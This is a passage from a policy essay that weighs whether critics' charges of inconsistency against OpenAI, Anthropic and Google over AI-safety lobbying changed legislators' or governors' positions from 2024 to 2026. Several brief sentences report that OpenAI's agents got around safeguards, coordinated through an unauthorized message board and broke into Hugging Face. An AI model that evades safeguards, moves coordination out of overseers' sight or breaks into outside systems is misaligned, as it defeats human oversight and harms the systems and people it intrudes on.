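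OpenAI's objection is hard to reconcile with its chief executive's plan. Axios reported that all three of the summer's proposals called for outsiders to examine frontier models before release. OpenAI may sincerely believe that only a national or international body should do this, since evaluators need scarce expertise and access to secrets. But its letters recommended the weaker Illinois audit. OpenAI could resolve this doubt by endorsing the Massachusetts evaluations as a federal requirement. Google's position is easier to defend because Hassabis proposed that reviews start out voluntary.

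Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House had passed its version of the bill by 148 votes to 2 on July 8, without any frontier AI rules. Six legislators have been trying to reconcile the two chambers' versions since July 30, and they had not finished by December 3. New rules allow the legislature to vote on bills in such negotiations even though its formal session ended in July (Associated Industries of Massachusetts, 2026). The bill dies if the chambers don't agree by January 5. If they do agree, they may still drop the AI provisions, which Governor Maura Healey did not include in her original proposal.

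### Alex Bores restates the charge

In September, as the companies' warnings grew louder, Bores wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" and trade associations to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat audit requirements in states including Massachusetts (Axios).

This is the complaint about support, so critics have to show only that the lobbying and the public statements conflict.

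Bores was mostly right about Massachusetts. OpenAI publicly asked for outside scrutiny but privately urged legislators to require less of it. His claim was slightly too broad, though, because the Illinois model that OpenAI recommended to Massachusetts includes an annual audit. OpenAI had also endorsed such audits in Illinois while several trade associations were still fighting them. Bores had his own reasons to be angry, as a group partly funded by OpenAI's president had spent millions of dollars to keep him out of Congress.

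OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Ball said that he would prefer to have such a policy, but that OpenAI did not have one yet and neither did other companies. A law could fill that gap faster than voluntary action.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations fits its public statements well, but its lobbying in Washington caused more trouble. On October 16, Politico revealed a confidential draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to members of Congress.

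The draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators paid by the developers would report such risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The draft would also override some state laws.

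This was narrower than what Amodei had described in June. He had wanted the government to block models that failed to meet "high standards of safety", and those could include a model whose danger was serious but not imminent. The grounds for blocking a release also left out his fourth risk, automated AI research.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. He thought the draft read as if Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Requiring a danger to be imminent does not by itself make the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders also depend on an imminent risk. But a weak bill from the company best known for asking for strong ones could lower everyone's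 expectations.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the reaction put the company on the defensive. Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic's explanations of the bill did not quite match. In October a spokesperson said that it represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June. In December Amodei said he had not read it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said his staff wrote it because some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and that they had gone beyond what they were supposed to do. If so, Amodei did not deceive anyone about what he wanted, but members of Congress received the draft as Anthropic's position while he was publicly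 calling for stricter rules.

### The money behind Leading the Future

Besides lobbying, people in the industry also tried to influence AI laws through political donations. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and a related nonprofit, announced more than $100 million in backing when it launched in 2025. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together promised $50 million and each gave $12.5 million of it. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million each.

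The network spent about $8.2 million against Bores, who narrowly lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. It claimed in an early advertisement that laws like his RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Groups that favored stricter rules spent more than $19 million to support him. In February, Anthropic had given $20 million in its own name to one side of this fight.

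On June 1 OpenAI said that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations, and that no outside political group spoke for it. A spokesperson had also said that the company gave the network no money. Transformer found reasons to doubt that this account was complete. Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, had written in a May text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who did what, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say".

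Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI and that its two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, though he headed Build American AI and was describing who paid for his own work. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't determine from public records whether OpenAI gave it money.

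OpenAI acknowledges that Lehane advised the people who set up the network, but says he is no longer involved. People in AI policy circles also believe that he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked.

The network's positions have also moved with OpenAI's. In 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government for protection from state rules, and the network ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after OpenAI did, though only once the bill had passed. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions of dollars against the legislator who sponsored it. This pattern could mean that OpenAI influences the network, or only that Brockman does. Andreessen Horowitz's influence would explain it less well, since another group backed by the firm opposed both laws.

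### Whether an executive's gift is the company's position

Seven OpenAI employees responded to Brockman with their own money, giving more than $215,000 by July to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Leading the Future, Fearn reported. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who works on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of that and another $200,000 to a group supporting Bores. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly 1 percent of what Leading the Future's main super PAC had.

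OpenAI says Brockman donated in a personal capacity. The law treats a person's donation as their own, and executives are entitled to political opinions. OpenAI employees donated on both sides of the Bores race, so their donations can't all represent the company's position.

The donors do not have equal influence inside the company, though. Brockman, OpenAI's president and a co-founder, can help decide which bills it supports, which a research engineer usually cannot do. His gifts also went to a campaign about how governments should regulate his own company, so they are stronger evidence about OpenAI than gifts to an unrelated cause would be. Bruce Freed, head of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that studies corporate political spending, told Fearn that contributions by top executives can pose a serious risk to a company.

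The rule for trade associations, that a company answers for a group's message on its central business unless it publicly disagrees, works reasonably well here. OpenAI publicly disagreed with Leading the Future on June 1, in a statement that also criticized the network's tactics. By then the network had been operating since the previous year, and its campaign against Bores was nearly over. Employees had pressed Lehane to clarify the relationship, and some of them were pleased with the statement. One researcher said they could now show congressional staff a page where OpenAI said that no outside group spoke for it.

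Brockman's money is fair evidence of what one of OpenAI's most powerful leaders wanted, but weak evidence of the company's official position, especially after June 1. It isn't enough to support the charge on its own. Critics have better evidence in the letters that OpenAI's policy staff sent to Massachusetts legislators in August, because nobody disputes that those letters express the company's position.

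## Whether the charge changed any policymaker's position

Critics who accuse AI companies of inconsistency presumably hope to persuade the people who make laws, as well as to embarrass the companies. To show that the charge persuaded a particular official, they would need evidence of four things:

- **An earlier position:** The official had taken a public position on AI safety rules.
- **A later, different position:** The official then took a position that conflicts with the earlier one. Vetoing a strict bill and signing a mild one doesn't necessarily count, because one person can consistently do both.
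- **The official's own words:** The official cited the companies' inconsistency when explaining the change.
- **No better explanation:** Nothing else on record, such as a new AI model, a weaker bill or an election, explains the change as well.

No policymaker clearly met all four conditions between 2024 and 2026. The condition about the official's own words is strict, since politicians seldom admit that a critic changed their minds. An official could have found the charge convincing but given another reason in public. The test also ignores officials who already wanted rules and became more determined after hearing the charge. But without such a test, critics could credit the charge with every safety law that came after it.

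### Legislators who made the charge themselves

The officials who voiced some version of the charge already wanted rules. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, half a year before Lovely and Lessig published their articles in The Nation. He directed the complaint about promises at OpenAI in August 2024 and raised it again in 2025, when he presented SB 53 as a way to write the companies' commitments into law. He demanded less in SB 53 than in SB 1047, but that was because Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill.

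Bores had already got the RAISE Act through the New York legislature in June 2025, 15 months before he accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In September 2026, he and Wiener made a new request, that the companies agree to pace their development of more powerful models. They cited the behavior of OpenAI's agents, which had got around safeguards and coordinated through an unauthorized message board, and wrote that this "should serve as a warning shot to us all", according to the California State Senate. OpenAI was also releasing GPT-6 Astra at the time, its first model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

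A letter to Altman from two Massachusetts Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, comes closer to an official finding of hypocrisy. They pointed to "the discrepancy between your public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions" (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2024). Altman had told Congress in 2023 that it was vital for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including outside testing before release. Warren and Trahan contrasted this testimony with the GPT-4 test in India and the pressure on departing employees, both of which Saunders and Kokotajlo raised again two weeks later. The lawmakers also cited a former employee who had described safety work as rushed to meet release dates, and Altman's personal investments of at least $2.8 billion, some in companies that did business with OpenAI.

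They gave him two weeks to answer questions about whistleblowers, safety reviews and his conflicts of interest. OpenAI planned to give the federal AI Safety Institute early access to its next model, and one question was whether the institute would have the authority to delay or halt a release.

However, Warren and Trahan's accusation in the letter differs from the inconsistency charge. They compared what Altman said about safety with how OpenAI treated its products and staff. They did not mention a bill, OpenAI's lobbying or a date for AGI. They could not have cited OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, because OpenAI wrote it 13 days later. Their own letter did not mark a change in their position either, since they noted that they had already introduced bills to protect whistleblowers in other fields. They wanted to know whether AI workers needed a similar law.

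By June 2026, Trahan had gone from asking OpenAI questions to writing a federal safety law with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. She had already drawn considerable criticism for the three-year block on state laws in their 269-page draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her, according to LawAI, a research organization that studies AI and the law.

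This is a good explanation, and it doesn't involve anyone's hypocrisy. Dean Ball also said that a new model, OpenAI's o1-preview, had helped change his mind about regulation, though he was not yet a government official. Two people are too few to prove a pattern, but both changed position after seeing what a model could do, and neither credited critics' arguments about what companies had said.

Trahan's bills didn't win over everyone in Congress who wanted rules. On the day the draft appeared, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". When Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor, he said that AI was advancing rapidly and that the rules had to keep pace, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national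 rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan group that urged House leaders to act immediately, according to the title of a press release from her office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

### Lofgren and Newsom in 2024

Lofgren heard an argument very close to the charge and did not change her position. In his August 2024 reply to her letter on SB 1047, Wiener pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models. Seven weeks later she welcomed the bill's veto and repeated that rules should rest on empirical data.

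Lofgren's firmness is weak evidence about whether the charge is a good argument. She had not forecast AGI, so her own views did not conflict. A contradiction in OpenAI's statements could weaken her case only as far as she had relied on them. She could defend her main complaint, that there were no reliable tests for dangerous abilities, without them. To change her mind, critics had to show that rules could be useful without such tests, a point Casper and colleagues later argued.

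Some of the bill's supporters pointed to Google's influence. Transformer's opinion article *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* notes that Google lobbied hard against SB 1047 and was a major donor to Lofgren and to two other California Democrats who opposed it, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. Donations do not show why a legislator took a position, since companies also give money to people who already agree with them. But if Google's support did matter to Lofgren, the inconsistency charge probably would not have changed her position.

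Newsom had even more opportunity to hear the charge. Saunders and Kokotajlo addressed their letter about OpenAI's conduct to him. According to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), the bill's supporters also argued that it merely formalized promises most developers had made, and they cited Anthropic's warning of serious misuse within one to three years. Together these points cover the complaint about promises and much of the complaint about timing.

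Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, though he supported its safety aims and agreed in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller models could also be dangerous. He announced a new effort to design guardrails and promised to keep working with the legislature.

The charge implies that some safety law is timely, but Newsom had to decide on SB 1047 in particular. A governor can therefore accept nearly all of the critics' claims about the companies and still reject the bill.

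Transformer rejects Newsom's explanation. It calls it nonsensical to veto a bill for being too narrow when a broader one would have even less chance of passing. It instead blames pressure from rich opponents, noting that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. It also says that Ron Conway, a Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. These connections are a reason to doubt that Newsom decided purely on the merits, but they don't show what he would have done without them. Anthropic itself thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

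### Newsom and Hochul in 2025

A year after vetoing one AI safety bill by Wiener, Newsom signed another, SB 53. The second bill was so much milder that he could have signed it without the change of mind that critics had hoped for.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 also has an explanation that doesn't involve the companies' consistency. After the veto, he asked a group of experts for advice, and in their report they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 contains all three. When he signed it, his office said the law built on the report, and he said it balanced protecting the public with letting the AI industry keep growing. He had announced a new effort on guardrails along with the veto, so signing a milder law looks more like carrying out that plan than changing his mind.

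The complaint about promises may still have helped SB 53 modestly, because a law that requires companies to do what they say they already do is easier to defend against the objection that it will drive them away. Wiener presented the bill in those terms. This shows that the companies' promises were a convenient starting point for legislators, but not that Newsom cared whether the companies were hypocrites.

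OpenAI's Lehane told Politico that Governors Newsom and Hochul worried about losing money from AI. If he is right, the companies' warnings about jobs and investment mattered more to the governors than whether the companies had contradicted themselves.

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that any one company had steered him and called the suggestion "a slap in the face" to the many people who had helped write California's laws. Neither account is fully reliable, because Lehane has a professional interest in appearing influential and a governor's office has an interest in denying that a lobbyist influenced it. They could both be partly true, since Newsom could have worried about California's economy without taking instructions from OpenAI.

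Hochul moved toward weaker rules, the opposite of what one would expect if the charge had persuaded her. In December 2025 she proposed removing the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky releases, weakening the penalties and extending the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, Fox News reported. Her changes reportedly followed California's law. The final act has a 72-hour deadline, so the bill's sponsors evidently reversed some of her proposed changes.

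Bores blamed the industry. Leading the Future, the network of super PACs partly funded by OpenAI's president, was already campaigning against him. He told Rolling Stone that he took this as "a message to the governor" that the network might target her next. This was his inference, and as a candidate he had something to gain from making it. Hochul's office complained of an "absence of federal leadership" and said that New York's approach should be a model for the nation.

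Hochul could also have had a respectable reason. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, argued that matching California would help create a de facto national standard. Such a standard would address the complaint about conflicting state laws, and a governor could accept that argument without any threat from a super PAC. Hochul's spokespeople did not respond when Politico asked about Lehane's account. She had not committed to the stricter version beforehand, so critics cannot say that she changed her position.

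### The vote against the moratorium

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On June 5, Amodei had argued in The New York Times that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off", according to Quartz. He wrote that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

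Amodei used his forecast to defend the states' power to make rules, so he was not contradicting himself. OpenAI's chief executive was as confident about AGI as Amodei, yet that March the company had asked the government for protection from state rules. A senator could have cited this alongside Amodei's article to make the inconsistency charge, but the moratorium's leading opponents made no such argument in their main public statements.

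Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, spoke against the moratorium on June 3, two days before Amodei's article, according to his office's *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025). The Congressional Record prints what is evidently the same speech under another senator's name (Merkley, 2025, *AI Civil Rights Act*). Markey warned of social media companies that target teenage girls with ads for weight-loss drugs, algorithms that deny medical care to the elderly, and biased hiring tools. He accused large technology companies of a decade of abuses, but his evidence concerned social media, and he did not mention AGI.

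Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cosponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. The committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes her as saying the Senate could not "just run over good state consumer protection laws", such as those against robocalls and deepfakes. She also objected that the provision would withhold $42 billion in broadband money from states that enforced their AI laws. Two weeks before the vote, she held a press conference with her Republican cosponsor, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Cantwell began with state laws on theft and fraud, according to the transcript in *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025).

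Blackburn changed her position more visibly than any other senator. She had opposed the moratorium, then agreed with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, on a compromise that would have cut it to five years and exempted some laws on children's safety and people's likenesses. She withdrew her support less than 24 hours later. According to News From The States, she called the language "unacceptable" because it did not let states protect children as fully as her bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would have.

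In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a statement from her office, Sen. Marsha Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". On the Senate floor she added, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Saunders and Kokotajlo had told Newsom much the same about Congress in answer to OpenAI's preference for federal rules, but Blackburn was criticizing the Senate rather than accusing a company of contradicting itself.

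In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia came closest to making an argument about forecasts. She had voted for the budget bill and wrote on June 3 that she had not known it contained the moratorium. According to the Washington Examiner, she argued that giving AI "free rein" was potentially dangerous because nobody, including the experts, knew what it would be able to do within a decade. Her argument closely resembles Amodei's, but she made it before his article appeared. She also called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. Her argument relied on the experts' ignorance rather than on the companies' confidence, which is the basis of the inconsistency charge.

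Opposition from the states explains the vote better than the companies' forecasts do. According to Cantwell, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the moratorium. California's House Democrats also expressed "strong objections" in a letter to Senate leaders from the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025). California Democrats who had opposed SB 1047 could oppose the moratorium without contradicting themselves, because objecting to one state bill is not a reason to block all state AI laws.

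The margin also overstates how many senators felt strongly. Only Thom Tillis voted no, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025), so even Cruz, who had fought for the moratorium, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. The Senate voted at about 4:30 a.m., during a long series of votes on other parts of the budget bill. It is hard to infer 99 senators' reasons from such a vote, let alone credit any particular argument with persuading them.

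At least one senator later cited the companies' forecasts. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2026 speech, Sanders (2026) quoted predictions by Amodei, Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. The speech shows that executives' forecasts had become useful to a legislator who wanted action. But he gave it almost eight months after the vote, and the inconsistency charge concerns a company's resistance to a law as well as its forecasts.

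### What happened when the companies asked for rules

The events of 2026 allow a rough before-and-after comparison. For two years, trade associations had told officials that it was too early for AI safety laws, and critics had replied that this contradicted the companies' own forecasts. Then the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI proposed rules themselves, and in September several of them supported a slowdown. Critics no longer had to persuade officials that the "too early" argument was insincere, because the most powerful companies had stopped making it.

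The Associated Press reported on September 15, 2026, in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News), that President Trump was leading the opposition to the executives' requests for regulation, Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to the White House. If officials had been holding back mainly because the companies told them to wait, these requests should have made them readier to act.

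Trump had responded the day before in three posts, described in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026). He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and said that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies. He argued that only China would benefit from restrictions and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also accused Amodei of hypocrisy, mocking him for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", but he used the accusation to argue against regulation.

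Vance did the same at greater length. On September 14 he told reporters that it felt "a little bit weird" for so many frontier companies to beg for regulation, and that it looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He did not say what he thought the companies were hiding. He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that dealt with the risks and kept the country ahead of China.

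Vance said on the All-In podcast that everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest and not seeking regulatory capture, according to the Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). But he told the companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He also complained that Anthropic's newest models had strong hacking abilities while companies that needed tools to defend themselves could not get them.

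Vance's argument resembles the inconsistency charge but reaches the opposite conclusion. Critics such as Lovely point out that a company fears its technology yet opposes a law, and they want the law. Vance objected to a company building technology it fears, and he wanted the company to stop or to sell better defenses. As Lumer argues, showing that someone is inconsistent doesn't settle which of their positions they should give up. A politician who dislikes regulation can therefore agree that AI companies are inconsistent and propose a remedy that requires no law.

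The weakness in Vance's remedy is that if Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would continue, which is why Amodei asked for coordination. Vance granted that Amodei was sincere, a point critics and companies had argued about for years, and still rejected his request. If an official can believe a company and still refuse to act, exposing another company's insincerity is unlikely to be enough to make that official act.

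Congress had its own reasons for delay, which would remain even if the companies became perfectly consistent. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, told the AP that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked whether Congress had balanced a budget or dealt with election security, and said, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" A bipartisan Senate group had recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but little came of it.

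Some members did act. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. He had been expected to vote against the moratorium a year earlier, so his position had hardly changed. The immediate cause of the investigation was again something an AI system had done.

The comparison has limits. OpenAI and Google were still opposing the Massachusetts rules, so the companies had not become entirely consistent. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and few legislatures pass major laws so quickly. New suspicions also replaced the old ones. When the companies renewed their pleas in December, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that perhaps they "just want regulation to cement their market position". The comparison still shows fairly well that the "too early" argument was not the only thing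 stopping Washington, so discrediting it could not have been enough.

### Trump's November remarks and the midterms

Trump softened his tone later in the fall. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

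This is less of a change than it seems. Trump had already signed an order in the spring setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, so he had accepted some oversight before he attacked the executives who wanted more. By late November he was again ruling out strong rules. His condition for guardrails concerned China, and it would have been the same even if every AI company had always supported regulation.

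The midterms will probably matter more. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Transformer did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

A safety law passed by the new Congress would not by itself show that the charge changed any member's mind, because the election could have replaced opponents of such laws with people who already supported them. To credit the charge, critics would need to find returning members who had opposed such laws, now supported them, and gave the companies' inconsistency as a reason.

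### Whether the charge moved the companies instead

The charge may have affected the companies more than policymakers. OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill, SB 3444, and endorsed audits in the weeks after its employees complained about its policy work. Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 disappointed safety groups and annoyed some researchers elsewhere in the industry, and a month later the company leaned toward supporting the bill.

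Different incentives may explain the difference. Many people join these companies because they take the forecasts seriously, so a company that contradicts its own warnings risks losing employees it cannot easily replace. Legislators depend on voters, few of whom would vote against a legislator because OpenAI had been inconsistent.

But the companies do not pass the test either. OpenAI expected Illinois to regulate AI anyway, and Anthropic leaned toward SB 1047 only after the legislature had amended it. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face also gave every developer a new reason to want rules by September. Given the timing of OpenAI's switch, internal criticism probably contributed to it, but no one can show even that much for Newsom, Hochul or Trump.

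### What records would settle the matter

Public statements are a poor guide to what persuaded someone, so better evidence would have to come from private records, especially the memos that governors' staff wrote about SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If Newsom's advisers told him in 2025 that the companies' forecasts had undermined their objections, that would suggest the charge had some influence on SB 53, even though he never mentioned it. If the advisers wrote only about jobs, the experts' report and the risk of companies leaving, the charge probably had very little influence.

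Dated drafts of Hochul's amendments, and the letters and calls her office received in late 2025, could show whether she was responding to OpenAI, the campaign against Bores or California's example. A complete search of the Senate debate on the moratorium would show whether any senator cited Amodei's article. OpenAI's answers to Warren and Trahan, and any notes on how their offices used them, would show whether the discrepancy the two legislators complained about led to legislation.

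Researchers could also test directly whether the charge persuades legislators or their staff. They could give participants the same summary of a safety bill and tell a randomly chosen half that a company opposing it expects AGI within three years. If that half supported the bill more often, the charge would have some persuasive effect, at least in an experiment. The researchers should include a third group that reads about an actual incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because Trahan, Hawley and the legislators who wrote the state laws all pointed to what AI systems had done or could do.
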